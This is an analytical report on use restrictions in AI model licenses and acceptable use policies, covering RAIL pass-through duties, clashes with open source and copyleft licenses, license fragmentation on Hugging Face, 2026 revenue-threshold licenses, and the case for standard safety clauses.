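# Safety terms in AI model licenses: fragmentation and the case for standard clauses

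## Licenses, use policies and models built on other models

An AI model license is a legal document in which a developer permits other people to use a model under certain conditions. People copy a model by copying its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that a computer adjusts during training and that determine how the model responds to an input. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, whatever its license allows people to do with it. Many developers of open-weight models include a safety clause (also called a "behavioral-use clause"), a term that forbids a use or sets conditions on it because it may cause harm. Many write their own wording. Other people then retrain, blend and shrink these models and build products on them, so one chatbot can be built on models from several developers, each with separate terms.

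"Open-weight" is a weaker label than "open source". The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) defines a system as open source AI only if its developer releases the training code and either the training data or a detailed account of it, as well as the weights. People must also be free to use, study, modify and share the system without asking permission.

### Three documents and the people they bind

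*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) lists four elements that every license needs: a licensor who holds exclusive legal rights, a licensee who receives permission, a description of the property, and the restrictions. The property here is intellectual property, such as copyright and patents. For an open-weight model, the licensee is whoever downloads or uses the weights. If that person breaks the terms, the licensor can sue for breach of contract or for infringement of the underlying rights, though how copyright applies to AI systems is still uncertain.

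An acceptable use policy (AUP) lists forbidden uses. It may be part of a license or a separate document, and it usually gets its legal force from a license or contract that refers to it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, covers everyone who submits inputs to the company's products, including people who use another company's app and may not know that the app runs on Anthropic's model, Claude.

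Many companies keep their weights private and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the provider's computers. The terms of service are the contract between provider and customer, and they apply indirectly to the customer's own users. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms*, a customer and its users may use the service only if they comply with the Usage Policy. OpenAI makes the customer responsible for what end users do through the customer's application, and forbids the customer to let them break OpenAI's policies. An API provider can also close a customer's account, whereas a developer who has published weights must rely on the threat of legal action, as Contractor and colleagues point out.

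Some of the restrictions in these documents protect the developer's business and have nothing to do with safety. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) notes that Meta's license for its Llama 2 models imposes extra licensing requirements on a product with more than 700 million monthly active users. This is a commercial clause. An example of a safety clause is the ban on using a model to give medical advice in the OpenRAIL-M license, which BigScience (2022), an open research collaboration, wrote for general use. The two kinds of clause need separate treatment because competitors might well agree on one wording for a ban on harassment but have little reason to agree on a user threshold.

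### What the next developer must pass on

Licenses also differ in what they require of people who redistribute the work. A permissive license, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, requires little beyond keeping the notices. The next developer can do nearly anything else, including releasing a changed version under stricter terms. A copyleft license, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), requires people who distribute derivatives to use the same license, usually with no further restrictions. Perens (1999), in *The Open Source Definition*, explains that programmers can take their modifications of BSD-licensed software private, but not their modifications of GPL software.

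Safety clauses usually come with a third arrangement, a pass-through duty, which requires the developer of a derivative to impose the original use restrictions on everyone who receives it. The RAIL Initiative, a volunteer group that promotes Responsible AI Licenses (RAILs), compares this duty to copyleft. The comparison is helpful but loose, because copyleft fixes the whole license, largely to keep new restrictions out, while a pass-through duty fixes only the original restrictions and lets the next developer set the price and add further prohibitions. On paper, then, each developer in a chain of models with pass-through duties may add restrictions but may not remove any.

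### One model from release to product

Anyone who distributes a base model under BigScience's OpenRAIL-M must include a copy of the license, which lists thirteen forbidden uses. The license counts a hosted service as distribution, so a company that only sells access to the model has the same duties as one that hands out copies.

A second developer fine-tunes the model (trains it further on a smaller dataset) to handle customer service in Portuguese. Her version is a derivative, because the license defines that word to include all modifications. She may sell it under a commercial license and add her own terms, but her license must include the thirteen restrictions as an enforceable provision. She must also mark the files she changed and keep the copyright notices. In *Open RAIL M Unclear*, the lawyer Mitchell (2023) interprets the license as requiring the developer only to make the restrictions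 enforceable, and finds it unclear who could enforce them.

Suppose a third person merges her model with another fine-tune of the same base, whose developer added a ban on gambling uses and a duty to pass that ban on. Merging computes new weights from the weights of existing models, for instance by averaging them, with no further training. The merged model derives from both parents, so it should keep the thirteen restrictions they share as well as the gambling ban. McDuff and colleagues expect that a system with components under different responsible AI licenses will most likely have to meet the stricter set. That rule works when one list contains the other. If each list has a ban that the other lacks, neither is the stricter set, and the person merging the models has to combine the lists.

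Someone who wants a copy of a model small enough for a laptop can quantize or distill it. Quantization stores each weight with less precision, and the result is clearly a modification of the original. Distillation is harder to classify. It trains a new, usually smaller model to imitate the larger one, often from the larger model's outputs, so the new model need not contain any copied weights. Whether it counts as a derivative depends on the license. BigScience's definition includes distillation, even through synthetic data generated by the original model, so the distilled model inherits the license's restrictions. Companies that sell API access can also restrict distillation by contract. With some exceptions, OpenAI forbids customers to use its models' output to develop competing models. This commercial clause binds customers without any transfer of weights.

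Finally, a travel company builds a booking chatbot on the compressed copy. The license covers people who use a model inside an end-use application, and the company must require its users to comply. The restrictions apply to the model and its derivatives but not to the surrounding code, and the license exempts even the scripts that come with the weights. Suppose the chatbot also calls a separate image model. For software, Perens distinguishes derivation, in which one program incorporates part of another, from aggregation, in which two programs merely sit on the same disk. By analogy, the image model and the language model each keep their own terms, and the company has to follow both.

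There are four developers between the laboratory and the traveler using that chatbot, so she receives the terms only if all four copied them correctly.

Pass-through duties have already shaped how people write licenses. The Freedom of Development Project's *Fair AI Public License 1.0-SD* is a variant for models derived from Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose license restricts how it can be used. The variant includes a section of prohibited uses to be compatible with that license. According to a note at the top, the variant "is not a free software license" because of this section, and is not recommended for anything but Stable Diffusion derivatives.

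### Why a safety clause excludes the open source label

Open-source software standards ruled out restrictions on use long before anyone licensed model weights. The Open Source Initiative maintains ten criteria that a license must meet before a program under it counts as open source. Under the sixth, in *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), a license may not restrict anyone from using the program "in a specific field of endeavor". The examples are business and genetic research, and the stated rationale is to stop licensors from shutting out commercial users. The rationale does not address harmful uses, but the rule has no exception for them, so a license that bans use for surveillance or medical advice does not meet the criterion.

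The fifth criterion forbids discrimination against persons or groups. Under its annotation, a license may remind people of export laws but may not include those restrictions in its own terms. By the same reasoning, even the mildest item on BigScience's list, a ban on breaking the law, looks doubtful.

Perens defends these rules with examples. The University of California, Berkeley, once released a circuit-design program under a license that barred the South African police from using it. He calls the sentiment laudable in the time of apartheid, but after apartheid ended, the ban still applied to people who had acquired the software under that license and to every version they derived from it. He also argues that abortion clinics and anti-abortion groups must be equally free to use a program, because their dispute belongs in Congress. Criminal law already covers people who would use software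 to commit crimes, and he thinks it is a misunderstanding to expect a license to repeat it.

The South African case is the most damaging of these for safety clauses because it shows a pass-through duty working as designed and outliving its purpose. The argument from criminal law is weaker for AI because it assumes that legislators have already dealt with the harm. Contractor and colleagues assume instead that law lags behind technology, that the people who write it often lack experience in computer science, and that licenses can address harms in the meantime. How much a safety clause adds therefore depends a good deal on which harms the law leaves uncovered, which varies by year and country.

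Vagueness is a separate problem. The license for JSON, a widely used data format, includes the condition that the software "shall be used for Good, not Evil". Contractor and colleagues observe that this condition violates the Open Source Definition, and that most users can easily persuade themselves they comply. They conclude that a clause needs clear language and criteria that someone can check.

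The RAIL Initiative concedes that its licenses are not open source. It also warns developers that if someone moves a popular model from a permissive license to an OpenRAIL, people who build on the new version can no longer release their work under an open source license, and some may stay with the old version or leave.

### From the first RAILs to Stable Diffusion

McDuff and colleagues date the proposal for responsible AI licenses to 2018, while the RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* says the group was founded in 2019. Both dates fit the account in VentureBeat's *RAIL debuts license agreements for the responsible use of AI*, in which researchers from Google, Microsoft and IBM released two licenses, one for source code and one for end users, after spending most of the previous year in discussions with Christopher Hines, the patent lawyer who wrote them. Clark (2019) wrote in his AI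 newsletter in February 2019 that the licenses barred a list of harmful applications, such as surveillance and crime prediction, and allowed the rest. Hines expected several legal challenges.

Contractor and colleagues then argued, in a 2020 preprint and at a 2022 conference on fairness and accountability, that nobody could enforce the many ethical guidelines companies had published for AI, and that licenses could turn the same principles into obligations. To show how, they drafted sample clauses, basing some on an ethical declaration and others on the known limits of particular models. One clause forbade using a weather model outside the northeastern United States, because the model was trained on data from that region and forecast poorly elsewhere.

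BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, was the first prominent test of Responsible AI Licenses (RAILs). Its license, dated May 19 (BigScience, 2022), left the development resources under Apache 2.0 and put use restrictions on the model and its derivatives. People kept asking whether BLOOM was open. According to the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, that confusion was one reason for a new name, OpenRAIL, for RAILs that allow free use and redistribution apart from the restricted uses. In August, BigScience published an OpenRAIL license for models in general. Stable Diffusion came out the same month under an adaptation, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, which omitted two of the general license's restrictions. By January 2024, McDuff and colleagues counted 41,700 repositories under RAILs on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

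RAIL licenses began to diverge almost at once. The RAIL Initiative's own list has eight licenses under six stewards, and one of the eight is a blank template that developers fill in with whatever restrictions they like. In a 2020 preprint, Contractor and colleagues had already warned that a mix of customized licenses could confuse licensees, and called for community standards for the elements of a license.

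That warning raises the question of whether differences between developers' terms weaken compliance and safety, and whether standard clauses would help. A standard clause has a fixed name and wording, and many developers use it unchanged. Bespoke terms are written by one developer for its own models. Standard clauses would help the travel company, since one familiar list is easier to read, copy and obey than four unfamiliar ones. They would suit the weather model less well, because it needs a restriction that would be useless on any other model. McDuff and colleagues favor a combination of standard and bespoke terms, which they call "standardized customization". How much standard clauses would improve compliance depends largely on why people fail to comply. Common wording can help a developer who misreads a term or loses it among several others, but it will do much less when a developer never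 opens the license.

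## What terms open models carry and how their safety clauses differ

Many license names attached to open models have no text that a developer could read in order to comply. For *Representing license permissiveness with partial orders* (2026), Oderinwale, Atkinson and colleagues collected 2,226 license identifiers, the short names that developers enter in a project's metadata, and found texts for only 996. All 747 identifiers from SPDX, a public index of software licenses, had texts, but only 249 of the 1,479 from models on Hugging Face did. Some of the 1,230 identifiers without texts may be misspellings or labels that somebody made up.

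### Counting the licenses

Most of the 2,226 licenses matter little because so few people use them. Oderinwale and colleagues counted 637,980 licensed models on Hugging Face in July 2026 and found that 11 licenses covered 90 percent of them. The other licenses covered about 64,000 models. The site held 2.95 million models in total, so by this count nearly four in five listed no license.

Oderinwale and colleagues also reduced the licenses to 13 yes-or-no features, such as whether a license requires credit to the author or permits commercial redistribution. Of the thousands of possible combinations, they found 99, and ten of those accounted for 57.5 percent of the licenses. This is probably good evidence that most new licenses are needless near-copies in their ordinary software terms, but it is little evidence about their safety clauses. All 13 features come from older taxonomies of software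 licenses and none concerns a forbidden use, so two licenses could match on every feature even if one bans military use and the other allows it.

The researchers had three language models judge which license was more permissive in each pair drawn from the 93 in Hugging Face's menu. The models mostly agreed on the order. But GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 also marked about three-quarters of the pairs as trade-offs, in which each license is looser than the other on some point, while Qwen 3.5 marked only about a third. This gap makes the exact proportion unreliable, but even the lowest figure means that a developer using two licenses often can't just follow the stricter one.

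Popular models give a better idea of what most people encounter. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the model cards, or documentation pages, of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. It classed the licenses of 307 models (61.4 percent) as permissive, including 223 under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT. Only 106 models (21.2 percent) had an acceptable use policy. Of these, 89 had a bespoke license with use rules built in, and the other 17 were versions of Google's Gemma, which has a separate policy. Another 75 models had no explicit license.

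Among the most popular models, those without a list of forbidden uses outnumber those with one by almost four to one, although people usually describe fragmentation as a clash between many such lists. A standard clause would affect models without a list only if their developers chose to add it, and developers who now use Apache 2.0 or MIT would lose the open source label by doing so.

The amount of safety-related language in a model card seems to depend largely on the developer. Chae and colleagues found practically no relationship between that amount and the model's downloads, but cards from the same developer closely resembled each other. Meta's and Google's cards contained a lot of safety-related language, while those for Qwen, Alibaba's model family, contained little. The measure is crude because its keywords include ordinary words such as "capabilities" and "security", but the pattern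 by developer is clear enough. A few companies could therefore strengthen or weaken the safety terms on a large share of popular models fairly quickly.

### Why the RAIL share halved

McDuff and colleagues found that RAILs covered 1 percent of licensed models on Hugging Face in September 2022, 10 percent in January 2023 and 24.0 percent in January 2024. But *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) puts the share at 12.1 percent in May 2025, compared with 61.5 percent for open source licenses.

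The two studies define the group differently. The 2024 study counted licenses from the RAIL family and listed the Llama 2 license, which also has safety clauses, separately. The 2025 study used "RAIL" for any license with safety clauses. Adding the 3,566 Llama 2 repositories to the earlier count raises the January 2024 share to 26.0 percent. On the wider definition, the share therefore fell from at least 26 percent to about 12 percent, a slightly larger decline than the published figures show.

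The number of models under such licenses still grew, though more slowly than the number under other licenses. Almost 650,000 models had a license in the 2025 data, and 12.1 percent of that is nearly 79,000, compared with about 45,000 sixteen months earlier. McDuff and colleagues are therefore right to speak of increasing adoption.

The RAIL share may have fallen partly because people uploaded a great many language models under Apache 2.0, which would lower the share even if no developer of image models dropped a clause. In the 2024 data, image generators were the largest group of models with safety clauses, because of Stable Diffusion. Many of these repositories can't have had much use, since RAILs ranked second by number of repositories but only fourth by downloads.

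But some developers dropped their safety clauses. The Chinese company DeepSeek included them in the license for its V3 model and then released R1 under MIT. Stable Diffusion went from a license with safety clauses to an open source license and back. The Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit, moved its training dataset Dolma from a license with use restrictions to an open data license, which enabled it to release the OLMo models, trained on Dolma, under Apache 2.0. In their 2025 paper, McDuff and colleagues attribute this kind of switching to uncertainty, because developers have neither standard wording nor court decisions to rely on. If they are right, that supports standard clauses. The Dolma case suggests that developers also switch because they want an open source license for whatever they build next, which standard wording for a safety clause wouldn't give them.

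### Families with permissive licenses and families with use policies

Several well-known model families now have no safety clause in their licenses. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), an overview from a Chinese business news site, reports that Zhipu released GLM-5.3-Flash in August 2026 under the plain MIT license, which has no such clause. The license for Zhipu's first open model, ChatGLM-6B, allowed only noncommercial research. The licenses for the next two versions allowed commercial use after registration, and since GLM-4.5 Zhipu has released its new flagship models under MIT.

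DeepSeek also uses MIT for V4-Pro, according to Huxiu. Its older agreement included use restrictions in an attachment, which according to Chae and colleagues covered military uses, personal data, automated decisions and discrimination, among other things. A company that moves from V3 to V4-Pro is no longer bound by any of these restrictions. DeepSeek seems to protect its income through its prices rather than its license. On the day it released new V4-Pro weights in August 2026, it raised the peak price of output through its own API from 6 to 27 yuan per million tokens.

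The 2025 paper by McDuff and colleagues lists IBM's Granite, Microsoft's Phi and models from the French company Mistral among those with open source licenses and no safety clauses. Microsoft does ask Phi users to obey the law and to think carefully before using the models for anything high-risk, but the license does not require either. OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models in 2025 under Apache 2.0, with a short, separate usage policy.

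Meta and Google wrote more detailed rules. Llama 4's acceptable use policy is part of Meta's community license, and the penalty for violating it is termination of the license. Gemma's Prohibited Use Policy is part of Google's terms of use, which let Google restrict a violator's usage. Chae and colleagues find that both policies share core bans on harming people or infringing their rights, breaking the law, and deception. Llama's policy also forbids developers to hide known dangers from users, and Gemma's covers sexually explicit content. Nearly all of these are safety clauses, unlike the user threshold in the Llama 2 license.

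### The revenue thresholds of 2026

Most of the new terms that Chinese developers introduced in 2026 concern money. The developer Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in July under a license that resembles MIT, with extra conditions for large businesses. MiniMax had already released its M3 model under a "community license", and Alibaba wrote two different licenses for models in its Qwen3.8 series. It kept Apache 2.0 for a smaller one, Qwen3.8-27B, as reported in eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. The bespoke licenses require some businesses to obtain a separate agreement before they use the model commercially:

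| Model | Who needs a separate agreement | Revenue threshold | Whose revenue counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | Any commercial user | None | Not applicable |
| MiniMax M3 | Any commercial user above the threshold | $20 million a year | Products and services that use the model |
| Kimi K3 | Companies that sell access to models | $20 million in any 12 months | The company and its affiliates |
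| Qwen3.8-Max | Companies that sell access to models, and makers of coding or office assistants | $50 million in any 12 months | The company and its affiliates |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | The same businesses as for Qwen3.8-Max | None | Not applicable |

Suppose a company earns $30 million a year, all from a coding assistant, and doesn't sell direct access to models. It can probably build on Kimi K3 without asking for permission, because Moonshot AI exempts products that only embed the model in particular features. It can build on Qwen3.8-Max as well, because its revenue is under $50 million. It needs written authorization for MiniMax M3 and, regardless of revenue, a separate license for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. None of these requirements depend on whether the assistant is dangerous.

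The thresholds also measure different things. Huxiu points out that a startup with $19 million in revenue, all from selling model access, stays below Moonshot AI's limit, while a cloud company with $10 billion in revenue exceeds it on the first day it offers Kimi K3. The aim is to get a share of what cloud companies earn by hosting other people's models. Commentators disagree on how many companies the limit catches. The blog Interconnected published the view that $20 million is "comically low" and that almost all cloud platforms reselling models already exceed it. Huxiu notes that SiliconFlow, China's largest independent seller of model access, took in only about $7.7 million in 2025, so in China the clause mainly affects giants such as Alibaba and Baidu. Both views can be right, since they concern different markets.

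Some of these commercial terms are close copies, even between competitors. Qwen's Community License 1.0 for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next defines the business of selling model access in almost the same words as Moonshot AI's license. Both also require a product to display the model's name once it has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Moonshot AI had used the same two figures for Kimi K2 in July 2025, as the programmer Willison (2026) noted when he compared the K2 and K3 licenses. Developers evidently converge on terms when they can borrow a competitor's wording, even without a standards body.

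These licenses contain much less about safety. Kimi K3's license forbids no particular use and requires only that people comply with the law. The Qwen Community License has the same requirement and also forbids use that infringes anyone's intellectual property. A requirement to obey the law bans only what is already illegal, but it also makes illegal use a breach of the license.

MiniMax is the exception, as its M3 license ends with five prohibited uses: illegal content, any military purpose, harm to minors, false information meant to cause harm, and the promotion of discrimination or hate speech. In February 2026, the company released M2.5 under the MiniMax Model License, a long agreement with its own definitions. By April, M2.7 had the shorter MiniMax Non-Commercial License, which banned all commercial use without permission, and in June the company relaxed this to the threshold for M3.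 It rewrote the commercial clauses between April and June without changing the five prohibited uses. Developers could presumably also keep a list shared with other companies fixed while they change their commercial terms, with prices and thresholds in a separate document.

### MiniMax H3 and its excluded territories

The license for H3, a video model that MiniMax released later in the summer, restricts use by location. People in its "Excluded Territories" need a separate license to run the weights. The Hugging Face user Shinku, in *People in the United States of America can't use this model*, quotes these territories as the European Union, the United Kingdom, South Korea and the United States.

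MiniMax's regional exclusion may not be a safety clause. For the United States, MiniMax's *Q&A About License* cites the company's copyright dispute with major Hollywood studios over AI video. For the EU, the UK and South Korea, it cites changing regulation of AI-generated video. These reasons mostly concern MiniMax's own legal exposure, and the exclusion covers harmless uses as well as harmful ones, even at home.

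The exclusions are also partly about safety. MiniMax will license organizations in the excluded territories if they commit to safeguards that meet local requirements. It also sells access to H3 through its API everywhere, including those territories. It says it can control misuse involving minors and other harmful content when the model runs on its own computers, but not once people have the weights. Developers seldom admit so plainly that they don't expect license terms alone to control what people do with a model.

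The exclusion may not keep the weights out of the four territories. One commenter on the same page said that nothing stops people there from downloading the model, and that only companies will comply, to avoid the risk. The application form also seems designed for companies. It requires a company name, and an independent developer who wanted to follow the rules had to ask what to enter.

### Seventy-seven clauses and twenty-two kinds of harm

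The best attempt to compare safety clauses across licenses is still the 2024 study by McDuff and colleagues. They took 77 clauses from seven licenses: the AI Pubs RAIL for academic papers, BigScience's OpenRAIL, an OpenRAIL for code models, the licenses for Llama 2 and Falcon (a language model), the Allen Institute's ImpACT licenses, and the license for GRID, a robotics platform. Two of the researchers labeled the clauses independently, refined their categories and mapped them onto existing frameworks for AI harms. They identified 22 types of restriction.

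Almost all the licenses restrict discrimination, disinformation and lawbreaking, and most restrict invasions of privacy. Only some restrict medical or military uses. Falcon's license has a noticeably shorter list of restrictions than the others, while the OpenRAILs and ImpACT licenses have long ones. Nearly every clause prohibits a use outright, but a few make exceptions. One type bans medical advice from an unaccredited system, unless a medical professional oversees it or the use is internal research with independent oversight. Another bans imitating a person's face or voice without their informed consent.

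Twenty-two types is a fairly small number, and some could probably be merged easily. Harassment appears twice, once with defamation and once with bullying, and two types concern activities that risk death or bodily harm. But the categories also hide some differences. The researchers found separate clauses against actively deploying weapons, building or improving military weapons, and military surveillance. A contractor who uses a model to plan meals on an army base would break none of these three, but would probably break MiniMax's ban on supporting "any military purpose".

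Even people in the field find differences like these hard to see. One of the four AI developers the researchers interviewed had decided against modifying an open source license because it is hard for anyone to "know the difference between license A and B".

### Three developers on harassment

In a 2025 paper, McDuff and colleagues split the safety clauses of each license into two-word sequences and measured what percentage of these each pair of licenses had in common. Some licenses were almost identical, and most shared at least 10 percent with at least one other. They conclude that the restrictions overlap a good deal in both intention and wording, and that most licenses draw on a list of about 25 clauses.

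The evidence for overlap in intention is better than the evidence for overlap in wording. Ten percent is a low bar, because any two legal texts in English will share sequences such as "of the". Developers can also express the same idea in entirely different words. As an example of similar restrictions, McDuff and colleagues quote three clauses on harassment:

- BigScience's OpenRAIL-M forbids using the model "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others".
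- Meta's policy for Llama forbids people to "promote, incite, or facilitate the harassment, abuse, threatening, or bullying" of individuals or groups, or to engage in it.
- Google's policy for Gemma covers content that may harm people, including "facilitating methods of harassment or bullying to intimidate, abuse, or insult others".

The BigScience clause shares no two-word sequence with either of the others. All three clearly forbid a campaign of threatening messages, but their wording matters in less clear cases. BigScience's clause arguably bans a satirical poem about a mayor, because the poem disparages him, whereas Meta's and Google's clauses seem to require something closer to bullying. Meta's clause explicitly covers a post that urges others to harass the mayor, because it includes the words "promote" and "incite". Under BigScience's clause, someone would have to argue that urging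 others to harass him counts as using the model to harass him.

These differences look like accidents of drafting, since BigScience probably didn't mean to outlaw satire and Meta probably didn't mean to permit something BigScience forbids. Standard clauses could easily remove such differences, because no developer would have to give up anything it cares about.

Kevin Klyman's 2024 study of acceptable use policies also found fragmentation. As Chae and colleagues summarize it, prohibited uses differ substantially between developers, developers disclose little about enforcement, and private companies set these norms on their own. In Klyman's view, such restrictions are defensible only if they are clear, predictable and proportionate, and if society broadly agrees that the conduct is wrong. A ban on exploiting children easily meets these conditions. BigScience's term "disparage" is too vague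 to meet them well, and a ban on all military uses lacks broad agreement because most countries have an army that many of their citizens support.

### Uses that one license allows and another forbids

The licenses differ in substance most clearly on military use. A logistics firm that schedules deliveries for an army may use Kimi K3 if the work is legal, but it may not use MiniMax M3. It may use DeepSeek's V4-Pro but not DeepSeek's earlier V3. Clearer wording wouldn't help the firm, because it can already understand all of these licenses. They differ because the developers want different things, and what DeepSeek wants has changed over time.

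The licenses also differ on medical advice. BigScience's OpenRAIL-M and Stable Diffusion's license restrict it, but MiniMax's five prohibitions do not mention it. In Chae and colleagues' comparison of five AUPs, Stable Diffusion's license restricts medical and legal uses but not military ones, while DeepSeek's older agreement restricts military uses but not medical ones. Each developer seems to have restricted the harms it worried about most, and someone following both licenses would have to avoid more uses than either one forbids.

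An optional standard clause on military use could still be worth having. With fixed wording, "no weapons" and "no military purpose" would each mean the same thing in every license that included them. The logistics firm would still be allowed to use only some models, but it could tell more quickly which ones.

### Qwen's usage policy

Alibaba published a usage policy on Qwen's website in 2025, but neither the model cards nor the licenses refer to it, so a developer can use Qwen models without knowing that Alibaba forbids some uses. According to Chae and colleagues, the policy restricts harm, lawbreaking and deception, and has further rules on high-risk uses, abuse of the platform and the protection of minors. Qwen models made up 96 of the 500 in their survey, nearly all of them licensed under Apache 2.0 and a few under MIT.

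A developer who downloads one of these models from Hugging Face finds no terms with it except Apache 2.0. She could build a product in a high-risk field that complies with that license but violates Alibaba's policy. It is doubtful that the policy could bind her, given the broad permissions in Apache 2.0. In practice the question would hardly come up, because she wouldn't know that the policy exists.

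Alibaba may not have meant the policy to cover people who run its models on their own computers. The penalties that Chae and colleagues list include warnings and removal, which make sense for an account on Alibaba's own service but little sense for a file on someone's laptop. The term "platform abuse" also suggests a hosted service. If the policy covers only that service, the most widely used open-weight models in the survey have no safety terms beyond the law. Outsiders can't currently tell whether this is the case, though Alibaba could say so if it is.

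The ambiguity also affects the statistics. Chae and colleagues left Qwen out of their count of AUPs because nothing in the models' documentation cites the policy. Including it would have raised the share of popular models with an AUP from 21.2 to 40.4 percent. Leaving it out seems right if the point is to measure what developers see, but the headline figure depends heavily on how one treats a single company.

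Alibaba says that people have made more than 300,000 derivative models from Qwen, eWeek reports. Because the usage policy was never in the parent models' license files, most of these derivatives probably comply fully with their parents' licenses without including any of the policy.

Alibaba could easily have referred to the usage policy in the Qwen Community License, which it wrote for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in August 2026, but the license does not mention the policy. It does define an "AI Work Assistant" in considerable detail and gives several of Alibaba's own products as examples.

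## What happens when different terms meet in one model

A developer can usually obey several licenses at once, even very different ones, because most license terms only list things to avoid. Combinations mostly fail when one license restricts what other licenses may contain.

### Permissions, duties and prohibitions

*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts license terms into permissions, duties and prohibitions. Two licenses conflict when one requires something that the other prohibits. For example, a model's license might require people to share source code when they distribute the model, while the license of the application built around it forbids sharing that code.

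If the two licenses don't conflict, the developer has to perform every duty in both and avoid everything that either one prohibits. She may do anything else that both permit. Both must give permission because copyright reserves acts such as copying and modifying to the owner, so if a license doesn't grant the right to do one of these acts, the act is effectively prohibited. When several licenses apply, each additional one can reduce what the developer is allowed to do but can't add to it.

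It follows that two lists of forbidden uses never conflict, because a person can always obey both by avoiding everything on either list. But the combined lists may leave few permitted uses. The sample clause mentioned earlier forbids using a weather model outside the northeastern United States, while MiniMax's license for H3 excludes the entire United States. Although these terms don't conflict, a television studio that wanted to run both models on its own computers would have nowhere to do so without a separate license from MiniMax.

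Some terms worded as bans in effect require developers to act. For example, Meta's policy for Llama forbids developers to hide known dangers from users, which amounts to a duty to disclose them. That duty could, in principle, conflict with a confidentiality clause in another license.

A developer can also meet most duties together, since one file can hold any number of copyright notices. Many duties begin only when somebody distributes the work, as Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out for open source licenses in *They've Stolen My GPL-Licensed Model!* So a developer can often use the combination privately even when the terms do conflict.

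### Why copyleft and a pass-through duty collide

The GPL requires anyone who distributes a work based on GPL code to "license the entire work, as a whole, under this License", and it forbids them from adding further restrictions. BigScience's OpenRAIL-M requires the license of every derivative to include its thirteen use restrictions. If a work is a derivative under both licenses, no one can distribute it and comply with both, because OpenRAIL-M requires restrictions that the GPL forbids.

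This conflict would remain whichever uses the license restricted, even if BigScience cut its thirteen restrictions to a single, perfectly drafted ban on building weapons. Standard wording for safety clauses therefore can't solve it unless the maintainers of copyleft licenses agree to make an exception for that wording.

Two pass-through duties get along much better, because the license of a merged model can contain both parents' lists.

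Creative Commons licenses with a "share-alike" condition work much like the GPL, because they require adaptations to use the same or a compatible license and bar extra restrictions. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model, NeuralLLaMa-3-8b-DT-v0.1, for which this creates a conflict. Its page names three parents, but the researchers traced 19 ancestors. Their licenses subject the model to Meta's terms for Llama 3, a ban on commercial use, and a share-alike condition that also bans commercial use. The developer can comply with the ban on commercial use by not selling the model, but the share-alike condition conflicts with Meta's terms because those terms are extra restrictions.

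The name of the share-alike ancestor, Llama-3-Soliloquy-8B-v2, suggests that it was already a Llama model. If so, its developer may never have had the right to offer it on share-alike terms, and the mistake would have happened before the merge. The researchers found 28,392 models with mixed ancestry of this kind, about 3 percent of the 908,449 they examined. The terms these models inherit don't necessarily conflict, but someone has to check whether they do.

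### Naming rules, training bans and excluded territories

Commercial clauses can also block a combination. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), Meta's license for Llama 4 requires anyone who distributes the model or a derivative to prominently display "Built with Llama". The license also requires anyone who distributes a model trained on Llama 4 or its outputs to give it a name that starts with "Llama".

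The display rule is easy to combine with the similar rules for Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, because a product can show three names. The rule about how a model's name must start is riskier, because a name can't start with two different words. If Alibaba copied it for Qwen, nobody could publish a model trained on the outputs of both families without breaking one of the licenses. The rule works only while few developers use it, so making it a standard clause would create more conflicts between licenses.

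Bans on training competing models can't conflict with another license's prohibitions, because they are prohibitions too, but they can rule out a project entirely. The Llama 2 license forbids using the model or its output "to improve any other large language model", with an exception for Llama 2 and its derivatives. A developer who merges Llama 2 with another model might rely on the exception if the result counts as a Llama 2 derivative. The exception clearly doesn't cover training an unrelated model on text generated by Llama 2. Meta seems to have relaxed this ban since, because the Llama 4 naming rule covers other models trained on Llama outputs.

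An excluded territory is best understood as a missing permission. The Llama 4 license grants no rights in its multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) to people who live in the European Union or companies based there, though they may use products that other companies build on these models. A French developer can't obtain these rights by complying more carefully, because the exclusion gives her no duty to perform. When several licenses exclude territories, a developer who combines the models needs to be outside every excluded territory. OpenRAIL-M would let a developer pass on such an exclusion as an added term, but the GPL presumably would not, because it bans further restrictions.

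### What mixing terms costs when nothing conflicts

Outright conflict between terms is the most dramatic problem with mixing licenses, but most developers will more often face fewer allowed uses and more license text to read and pass on.

How many allowed uses a merged model loses depends on how much its parents' lists of restrictions differ. If both parents have the same clause, the second copy rules out nothing more. This is probably the best argument for standard clauses that comes from combining licenses. When two developers want to ban the same conduct but word the ban differently, as BigScience and Meta did with harassment, anyone who merges their models has to satisfy the broader reading on every point. If both used a standard clause, there would be only one wording to satisfy.

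Switching to a standard clause would be easier under some existing licenses than others. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) describes a code model whose OpenRAIL license requires anyone who shares the model or a modified version to include "the same set of use restrictions or a similar one". The word "similar" might allow a developer to replace several nearly identical lists with one. BigScience's general license doesn't have this flexibility because it requires the thirteen restrictions themselves.

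Each additional set of terms takes more work to review, even if every term is harmless. Jewitt and colleagues note that several duties to display separate notices do not contradict each other, but a lawyer may still advise against the combination because it is hard to manage. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the open source company Red Hat, told TechTarget in *A legal minefield* that unfamiliar terms, a focus on restrictions and unclear drafting create a legal risk that real open source licenses don't. Red Hat's business depends on those licenses, but his point about familiarity is hard to dispute.

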